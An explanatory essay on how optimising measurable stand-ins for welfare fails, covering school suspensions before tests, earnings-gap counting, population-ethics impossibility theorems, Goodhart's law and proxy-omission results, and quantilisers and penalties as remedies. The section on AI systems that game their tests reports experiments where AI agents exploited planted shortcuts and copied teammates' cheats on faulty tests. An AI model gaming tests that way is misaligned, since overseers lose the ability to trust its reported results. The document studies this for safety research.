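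Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006) examined school suspensions in Florida over four years around the introduction of high-stakes tests. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that the data covered 41,803 incidents at 504 schools. Each incident led to the suspension of two pupils, and in 60% of incidents one was suspended for longer than the other. Comparing pupils from the same incident makes it less likely that differences in the offence explain the result. Schools punished low scorers more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the test dates, and only in the grades that took the tests. Differences in behaviour may well justify some of the longer suspensions, but they would not explain why the gap widened in those weeks and those grades.

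A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that excluding weak pupils would no longer help schools, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. Rewarding improvement changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the state compares a school's average with the previous year's, leaving out this year's low scorers still produces an apparent improvement. If it tracks each pupil's progress, the school benefits from leaving out the pupils it expects to progress least, though they are harder to identify.

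Schools can also move pupils out of the tested group. Deming (2016) notes that a school can raise its scores by encouraging weak pupils to drop out. It can also make them repeat the grade before the tested one. In Texas, higher tenth-grade scores came with sharp increases in the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school. Losing these pupils would raise tenth-grade scores whether or not schools planned it, and the correlation doesn't show that they did.

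### Men without earnings

Wage statistics can mislead in the same way even if nobody is trying to improve them. If the five people's levels are wages, and the two lowest-paid lose their jobs, the median wage among workers rises from 6 to 8. If such losses are more common in the poorer of two racial groups, the gap between the groups' median wages can narrow while the poorer group falls further behind.

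Bayer and Charles (2018), in *Divergent Paths*, measured how much the choice of who is counted affects comparisons of Black and white men's earnings in the United States. Earlier research had mostly compared men with jobs. Bayer and Charles included all men aged 25 to 54, using the census from 1940 to 2000 and the American Community Survey from 2005 to 2014. They counted men with no earnings, including those in prison, as zero.

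The trend in the earnings gap between Black and white men depends on whether men without work are counted. Among workers, the median gap fell by almost 60% between 1940 and 1980 and then stayed at 35–40% until 2014, according to NBER's *The Earnings Gap between Black and White Men* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the research. Among all men, the gap narrowed and then widened again. The last column below shows Bayer and Charles's age-adjusted estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages.

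| Year | Median gap among all men (log points) | Black median as a share of the white median |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 100 | 37% |
| 1970 | 52 | 59% |
| 2000 | 53 | 59% |
| 2007 | 56 | 57% |
| 2014 | 68 | 50% |

By 2014 the gap had returned to its 1950 level. Between 1960 and 2010, the share of Black men who were not working rose from 18% to 37.8%, and the share of white men from 7.9% to 18.6%. Bayer and Charles attribute 43% of the growth in the difference between these shares to imprisonment, 34% to men leaving the labour force and 22% to unemployment. Most of the widening in the earnings gap since 1980 came during the Great Recession. Part of that widening could therefore reflect a bad job market, although most of it persisted into 2014. At the 90th percentile, the gap among workers followed the gap among all men more closely, as one would expect if most of the men who were not working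 would have been low earners.

Because the median is insensitive to extremes, researchers can include men without work when estimating what the median man could earn. They need only assume that these men would have earned less than the median. To estimate the mean, they would have to guess how much each of them would have earned.

### When births and deaths are within reach

A health service that tries to raise the average welfare of its living patients gets a better figure when the sickest die. If an optimiser can let people die but can't raise anyone's welfare above 10, it maximises the mean, median or minimum welfare of the five people by leaving only the person at 10 alive.

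To judge births as well, we need a zero point for welfare. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) sets it at the welfare of a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person living it. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero and not worth living if it is below. The table shows how some changes to the group of five affect four objectives, assuming the original people who remain keep their welfare levels.

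| Change | Sum | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The two lowest die | 24 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ten new people at 1 | 40 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| One new person at −1 | 29 | 4.8 | 5 | −1 |
| Two new people at −100 and four at 9 | −134 | −12.2 | 8 | −100 |

An optimiser that maximises the sum creates the ten people whose lives are barely worth living. It would also replace the original five with 31 people at 1, and it would prefer slightly more than a trillion people at 1 to ten billion at 100. Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. Arrhenius paraphrases Parfit's picture of such a life as assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak. Henry Sidgwick had come close to noticing the problem in the nineteenth century. According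 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, he wrote that utilitarians should want the population to grow past the point where average happiness is greatest.

The mean avoids this but leads to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person with a life not worth living lowers the mean to 4.8, while adding ten people with lives worth living lowers it to 2.7, so the mean ranks adding the one above adding the ten. It can even rank creating miserable lives above creating none. In a case Parfit called Hell Three, tyrants torture almost everyone, and any children would suffer slightly less than their parents, so having them raises the mean.

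The median also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, and it doesn't depend on how miserable the new lives are. Adding two people at 4.9 to the original five lowers the median to 4.9, while adding one person at −1,000 lowers it only to 5, so the second addition ranks higher. If enough better-off people arrive at the same time, added misery doesn't lower the median. In the last row of the table, two people have terrible lives, but the four newcomers at 9 raise the median to 8, the same as if the two worst-off had died.

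Several philosophers and economists have looked for a compromise between the sum and the mean. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows with population size but levels off, so that the rule behaves like the sum for small populations and like the mean for large ones. Arrhenius tests it on a single person with welfare 100, where each further person adds 90% as much to the factor as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the rule still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

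Another rule subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up. If that level is 3, a person at 1 contributes −2 and a person at −1 contributes −4, so adding three people at 1 (−6 in total) is worse than adding one at −1. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, for a broad class of compromises that meet a mild condition on their behaviour in the limit, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one. There are technical ways to avoid both, but *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard Axioms in Population Economics* (2025) finds that the escape is superficial, because the impossibility returns with slightly stronger versions of the two conclusions.

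### An impossibility theorem for objectives

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that these failures are not peculiar to a few badly chosen formulas. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied the result to AI systems. Any objective that ranks all possible populations consistently, using only people's welfare, must lead to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Two are the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. The other four are:

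- **Anti-egalitarian:** an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.
- **Anti-dominance:** a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- **Anti-addition:** adding a group of people can be bad, although adding a larger and worse-off group would be less bad.
- **Extreme priority:** no number of very good lives can make up for one person dropping from just above zero to just below it.

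The minimum avoids the first five but implies extreme priority. The median implies the Sadistic conclusion. It also implies the anti-egalitarian conclusion, since it ranks five people at welfare levels of 0, 0, 7, 7 and 7 above five people at 6.

The proof uses a set of populations that the opposite principles rank in a circle, with each at least as good as the one before it and the first at least as good as the last. Eckersley includes a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's with the same structure. Its first principle, the quality condition, holds that some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large. Suppose ten people, each with welfare 100, are such a population.

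1. Raise the ten people to 101 and add 1,000 others at 1. The original people gain and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse than the starting point.
2. Give all 1,010 people a level of 2. If the badly-off group is large enough, a principle of inequality aversion makes this at least as good as step 1.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better than step 2, because everybody gains.

The population in step 3 must therefore be better than the ten people at 100. But a level of 3 is very low, so the quality condition makes the ten people at least as good. (Inequality aversion guarantees only that some number of added people is enough. If 1,000 is too few, the argument works with a larger number.)

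An optimiser that assigns a number to every outcome can't rank outcomes in a circle, so its objective must break one of the principles. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. A weighted mixture of total and average welfare doesn't help either, because weights that seem reasonable for today's population could leave the average with almost no influence if technology later allowed a far larger population.

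Many philosophers reply that we should accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, usually the Repugnant one. Michael Huemer defended it in 2008, and anyone who finds the three steps above convincing has an argument for it. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021) agree that an adequate theory doesn't have to avoid it. Their reasons differ, so their agreement is not an endorsement of maximising total welfare. *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary for population ethics*, a summary of their statement, explains that some of them believe the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think little depends on it, and others think it makes no sense.

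Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't end the difficulty either. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proved another theorem that replaces the requirement to avoid the conclusion with a weaker, more plausible one. Someone who maximises total welfare must accept that many terrible lives, together with enough lives barely worth living, can be better than a population of very happy people.

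Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any of the six conclusions into a powerful system while experts disagree and there is no political consensus. He would have the system's objective represent uncertainty instead. The case for caution is stronger for an optimiser than for a philosopher, who can accept the Repugnant Conclusion as a remote implication of a good theory. An optimiser that controls births would have a reason to bring it about.

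### Fixing the list in advance

A more modest safeguard is to decide who counts before the optimiser acts, and to keep everyone on the list whatever happens to them. Bayer and Charles similarly studied all men in an age range instead of only those with jobs. Suppose anyone missing from the five-person example counts as 0. If the two lowest disappear, the levels become 0, 0, 6, 8 and 10, and the mean falls from 6 to 4.8 instead of rising to 8. The median stays at 6. The fixed list removes the reward for excluding the two people, but a median maximiser still has no reason to keep them alive.

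Exceptions to the list restore some of the incentive to leave people out. No Child Left Behind required schools to test at least 95% of their pupils, so a school of 100 where 70 pupils were likely to pass could leave out five who would fail and report a pass rate of almost 74% instead of 70%. A school that knows the date of the list in advance can also encourage weak pupils to leave before then.

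A list of people alive today gives no weight to anyone born later, so an optimiser could use up a water supply over the lifetimes of the people on the list. Eckersley raises a related concern that AI systems that learn by pooling the preferences of existing people could amount to a dictatorship of the present. Adding each child at birth would protect future people better, but an optimiser that maximises the mean could then raise it by discouraging births among the poor. A separate floor for newcomers has a similar flaw, because an optimiser could meet it most easily by preventing anyone from being added to the list.

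Most such lists also omit animals. Including them requires a way to compare their welfare with ours. It also allows another version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which, as Arrhenius points out, the huge population with lives barely worth living could consist of sheep.

Even a list meant to cover every living person depends on records. Bayer and Charles cite research by Ariella Kahn-Lang suggesting that men at high risk of imprisonment, especially Black men, may systematically fail to report their work and earnings. The census also doesn't record whether someone has been in prison before. An official who drew up the list from such data could miss some of the worst-off men, and checking against the list later would not show that they were missing.

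## What happens when a stand-in for welfare is optimised

An objective that counts everyone can still go wrong, because it has to use something measurable in place of welfare. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that cause such failures, often in combination.

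### Four ways a measure stops tracking its goal

The regressional mechanism combines measurement error with selection. Suppose a city tries 100 support programmes and expands the one whose participants report the largest rise in life satisfaction. A programme can score well because it helps people or because they were surveyed in a good week, and the winner's score probably reflects both. If true effects and survey errors are normally distributed with equal variance, a programme that scores 2 points above average has an expected true effect only 1 point above average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the harm is mild because the highest-scoring programme still has the highest expected effect.

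The extremal mechanism occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the conditions in which people observed its link to the goal. Among people who work 20 to 45 hours a week, those who earn more may generally be better off, but a programme that maximises earnings could push people to work 90 hours and exhaust them. The original data may have covered too narrow a range to show the true relationship, or the relationship itself may change at some point. Losing weight improves the health of many obese patients, but a clinic that rewards weight loss without limit will eventually reward patients for starving.

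In the causal mechanism, intervening on the measure breaks its link to the goal. Suppose children in homes with many books do well at school, partly because richer parents can afford both books and tutors. A government that sends every family 200 books raises the number of books but doesn't change the parents' income. The simplest case is setting the measure directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades.

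The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own goals, like the Hanoi residents who cut off rats' tails to collect a bounty and then let the rats go. Similarly, if a government pays job centres for each client who finds work, the centres have a reason to sign up people who already have a job offer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that as optimisation gets stronger, these mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The adversarial kind is especially hard to detect in advance, because people have no reason to manipulate a measure until decisions depend on it. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence that a measure will still work as a national target.

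### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model of an optimiser whose objective leaves something out. The model describes the state of the world, *s*, by *L* attributes, and people's true utility, *U*, rises with each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A resource limit, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, prevents all the attributes from being high at once, because *C* also rises with each of them. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

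If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits must be at its lowest level there. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes would raise the proxy while staying within the resource limit. The optimiser would therefore not have reached the highest proxy score. This argument works however much people value the omitted attribute, and however closely it used to rise and fall with the others.

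Their example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the attributes' levels, and the squares of those levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one path the optimiser could take, with illustrative starting levels and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

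| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimiser first raises true utility from 18 to 20, the highest achievable level. After that, every gain in the proxy takes away something people value more. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where true utility falls by almost 2 units for a rise of about 0.1 in the proxy. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because the four are interchangeable in the formulas and any pair leads to the same final total.

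The losses in this example are limited because no attribute can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. If a condition that Neth calls Compactness holds and the lower limit on attributes is low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, Compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs tend to produce this pattern, because they make each further trade between attributes less worthwhile.

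### When the omitted attributes are people

Neth points out that the attributes in this model can be the well-being of different people. Omitting an attribute then means omitting a person, and the optimiser pushes that person's well-being to its minimum. If five people share 30 units of welfare and the objective adds up the welfare of only three of them, the other two end up with nothing. Changing the weights on the three wouldn't help the other two. The self-driving car that learns only from its passengers has an objective of this kind, though a car can do far less damage than the model allows.

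The theorem requires a proxy that depends on a fixed set of attributes and rises whenever any one of them rises, so it does not cover a median. A median maximiser also pushes people to the floor, as the earlier calculation for 101 people showed. But while an incomplete list determines in advance who loses, a median lets the optimiser neglect whichever people it needs to in order to get the highest median.

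### How much harm the model predicts

Neth's 2026 paper accepts the first theorem but argues that Compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm. In one respect it is too weak. Suppose we care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Compactness holds here. If we start with 2 of each and maximise happiness alone, we finish with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. The floor under beauty limits the damage, and the theorem guarantees harm only when that floor is low enough. If we had started with 3 of each, the same optimisation would have lowered true utility from 6 to about 4.25.

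Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we rescale true utility to lie between 0 and 1 while keeping all outcomes in the same order, compactness fails, but the optimiser makes the same choices and we still prefer the same alternatives to them. A condition for harm should not depend on such a rescaling.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every achievable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
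- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. The website meets both conditions. Its best state has all four attributes at 5, and with diversity at 0 the highest possible total is 17.3, which is below the starting total of 18. Maximising the proxy can also do harm when Actual Balance doesn't hold. If the site had started at levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, it would not meet that condition but would still finish lower, at 14.1.

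When the attributes are people, whether Actual Balance holds depends on the correct aggregation rule. If that rule is the minimum and nobody is at the floor today, pushing any omitted person to the floor makes things worse than they are now, so the condition holds. If it is the sum, small gains to a million others can outweigh the loss to one person pushed to the floor, so the condition may fail. The optimiser treats the omitted person the same way under both rules, and the choice of rule affects only whether the result counts as a failure.

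Neth's results describe where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. Optimising a proxy could improve welfare for decades before it starts to do harm, or it could do harm from the first step.

### Small disagreements and wrong weights

Omitting an attribute is a large error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harm a small error allows. In its first model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people value each one between 0 and 1. Developers train an AI system and check that its values differ from people's on no more than a fraction β of the states. A proxy is "catastrophic" if optimising it strongly enough always leads to the outcome people value least.

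In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. People would like both trains to continue straight, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

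The AI system agrees with people about three of the four settings, but a strong optimiser will choose the fourth. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check whenever the check allows even one disagreement. With twenty switches, one wrong setting out of more than a million would be enough. The result is less severe when many states are perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then undervalue all of them as well as overvalue the worst one. If 10 states out of 1,000 are perfect, it must be wrong about at least 11.

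In their second model, where the world varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy can pass any check of this kind, no matter how closely developers require the AI system's values to match people's, or across how much of the world. The proxy can match human values almost everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst possible state, and the chance that a random check finds the spike can be arbitrarily small.

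A third model covers proxies that include everything that matters but give it the wrong weights. An AI system runs a restaurant where two things matter, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it measures both accurately. Spending more on ingredients makes the meals better but means serving fewer of them. Cross and colleagues show that every efficient combination, meaning one where neither can rise without the other falling, is ranked highest by some objective that increases with both. One such combination is serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction at all.

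The same reasoning applies when five people share a fixed 30 units of welfare. Every division that uses all 30 is efficient, including giving them all to one person. Each of these divisions is the best outcome under some objective that rises whenever someone gains and no one else loses. An objective can therefore satisfy strong Pareto and still sacrifice people, even if it includes everyone and measures each person's welfare perfectly.

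Cross and colleagues offer an optimistic reading of their own results, since they prove that catastrophic proxies exist but not that training is likely to produce one. The proxy with a thin spike is not a natural function, and some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple ones. The railway table shows how little a high rate of agreement guarantees, but not how often a real system would have such a gap.

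### Why rare, large errors matter

The harm from a proxy also depends on the size of its largest errors, which can make stricter selection give worse results. Suppose a city is choosing among 1,000 programmes whose true benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A clerk records 990 of them correctly, but typing mistakes add 50 to the scores of the other ten, which are a random sample. The programme with the highest score must be one of those ten, so its true benefit is 0.5 on average, no better than a random choice. If the city instead funds the 100 highest scorers, it gets the ten mistakes and the 90 best of the rest, with an average true benefit of about 0.91.

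In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied this effect by writing the measure as the goal plus an error. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, and "strong" when it becomes harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Large errors are much more common under a power law, which has a "heavy" tail, than under a normal distribution, where they are extremely rare.

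When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, even weak selection can be counterproductive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, this can happen when the optimiser selects more narrowly than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and the errors instead follow normal distributions, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until the optimiser picks roughly the best option in 50 billion.

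If the errors are independent of the goal, selecting by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because an option with a higher true value always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score. This is no longer guaranteed when the errors depend on the goal. Suppose an inspector rates care homes by counting complaints, and residents of the most abusive homes are too frightened to complain. The largest errors then occur where welfare is lowest, and an official who looks for the home with the fewest complaints will tend to find the most abusive one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

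El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm that gradually changes its user's tastes. The developers' tests underestimated how strongly past recommendations influence what the user wants next. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score correlated with the user's true satisfaction at 0.8. The version with the highest test score gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction from any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how feedback between an algorithm and its users might produce very large errors.

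Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and classify the outcomes in more detail. In the "benign" form, the measure becomes less and less informative among the top options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they find only the benign form, whatever the correlation.

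They also give an example of the strong form, in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. If *m* is the score an option must exceed, the expected goal is eventually proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m^{\,b-1}},$$

where a higher *b* means that large errors are rarer. In this example, rarer large errors make the goal fall faster, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case. Someone choosing a measure of welfare therefore needs to know how large its errors can be and also whom they affect, because an error concentrated on the worst-off can do more harm than a larger one spread at random.

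### When optimising a proxy helps

These results do not mean that every proxy does harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, though about extreme risks, notes that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal. In the happiness and beauty example, maximising an incomplete proxy is better than doing nothing.

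Optimising a proxy often brings real gains at first. Wang and colleagues report that high scores from a reward model go with real quality early in a language model's training. The link weakens when strong optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar pattern and calls it Goldilocks' law. Under certain conditions, designers with limited information about the true goal can build a proxy that improves on the present, as long as the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designers have specified the goal in astronomical detail.

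In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which are less dangerous than heavy-tailed ones. They warn that future sources of reward could differ, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications. We can infer little from their measurements about objectives such as income or survey scores, where a few recording errors can be enormous.

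### AI systems that game their tests

Experiments show that AI agents often exploit a flawed measure when they find one. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine learning tasks in which researchers had planted optional shortcuts. The agents improved their scores illegitimately in 57.1% of runs, ranging from 20.8% to 76.1% for individual agents. Including a rule about validation in the instructions lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rule had the largest effect on GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

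In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such behaviour spreads. The agents had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

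Agents cheated more often when a sentence added to their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who worked without it in teams whose shared record of past work was still empty. Both groups had the same tests and the same rule against cheating, but the sentence made passing the tests look like the real target.

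Agents also copied one another. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheats did not stop the copying. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better when the system had not accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

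The models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents tested on a second problem cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show how readily cheating spreads once it starts, but not how often it starts in ordinary use or what happens when the measure concerns people's welfare.

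### Stopping, switching and combining proxies

The simplest remedy is to stop before the proxy does harm. In the website example, the best time to stop is when true utility reaches 20. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise to 14.1, so an optimiser that looks only at the proxy has no reason to stop. Neth notes that this remedy doesn't require measuring true utility exactly, but we do need to know whether it is rising or falling. That can be hard to tell, because harm may appear only after a delay or have some other cause. If the harm falls on a few people, it may go unnoticed while things seem to be improving overall. Stopping an AI system also requires that it let people switch it off.

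Another option is to hold the omitted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitably built proxy is then a true gain. If the website keeps diversity at 5 and community well-being at 7, it does best by setting revenue and engagement quality to about 3.6 each, which raises the total from 18 to 19.2. But it is hard to hold constant a large number of attributes that nobody has listed or can measure.

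Designers can also change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from spending a little more of the available resources on it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

For the website, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2*s*), so at the start it is ½ for revenue, 1/10 for engagement quality and diversity, and 1/14 for community well-being. They recommend using a proxy that contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, holding the others constant, and choosing the pair again at regular intervals. On the website, this means trading community well-being for revenue until both are at 5. All four attributes are then equally sensitive, and the site has reached its best state.

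In their model, repeating this procedure always leads to the best outcome. But as Neth objects, it requires designers to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and designers who could do that would have little need for a proxy. It also relies on Compactness.

Using more proxies at once reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the website's designers add diversity to the objective, the optimiser raises three attributes to about 5.8 each and lets community well-being fall to 0. True utility is then 17.3, well above the 14.1 reached without diversity but still below the starting total of 18. Additional measures help most when they cover something the existing ones omit, so five measures of revenue would not protect community well-being.

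### Choosing at random among good options

A quantiliser is an optimiser that chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of options, ranked by proxy score, instead of picking the single best one. The options come from a base distribution, such as the range of policies that officials normally adopt, and keep their relative probabilities from it. Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 paper. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, under which no option's probability can exceed 1/*q* times its probability in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of an option drawn from the base distribution.

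Suppose one in a million ordinary policies is disastrous. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of adopting a disastrous policy, even if the proxy ranks all the disasters highest. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. An optimiser that searches for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs because no check in their continuous model can rule out a catastrophic proxy.

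The protection is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. If the AI system at the railway junction treats all four settings as equally likely and chooses from the top half, it picks the crash half the time. If the base distribution is instead how human signallers set the switches, and they cause a crash once in a million times, the risk is at most two in a million. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has an independent one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

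With a welfare objective, a base of ordinary policies can also leave minorities unprotected. If 1% of those policies badly harm some minority, a quantiliser that chooses from the top 1% has no useful guarantee for that minority, because the bound on the risk of choosing a harmful policy is 100%.

Any limit on optimisation also gives up some benefits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an AI system optimise less strongly restricts its planning in every task, even harmless ones, and does not expect this to be worthwhile. It is more supportive of limiting how far ahead a system plans, since some ways of gaming a reward take several steps to set up. Losing some benefits is easier to accept when an error would be irreversible, such as when someone loses a home or dies.

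### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers can also penalise an optimiser for moving away from behaviour they already understand. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested this in *Correlated Proxies*, using a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars help control the flow. The true goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the optimiser maximised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while the drivers behind the blockage stopped and their commutes became arbitrarily long. The true goal reflected this harm because it was a sum, whereas the median commuting time might even have improved.

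Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a penalty for unusual situations would discourage this strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly such a system can do. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under existing behaviour, and let Δ be an improvement measured in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

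χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. To calculate it, take the situations that arise under the new behaviour, find how many times more common each one has become, average these ratios and subtract 1. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the proxy improves by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true goal improves by at least 1.25. If χ² is 100, the formula allows it to fall by as much as 2.6.

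The next table compares existing behaviour with that of systems trained on a proxy, without and with this penalty. Higher scores are better in every row. In the last row, a large reward model stands in for the true goal and a smaller one is the proxy.

| Task | Existing behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
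| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in all four tasks, though in the pandemic simulation it achieved little of the possible improvement. These results use the best-performing penalty strength for each task, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true scores. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation *r*, which also depends on the true scores.

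Whether a penalty works also depends on what it keeps the system close to. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time keeps every dose close to normal, but over time it pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual doses therefore failed to improve on existing treatment, while a penalty on unusual glucose levels succeeded.

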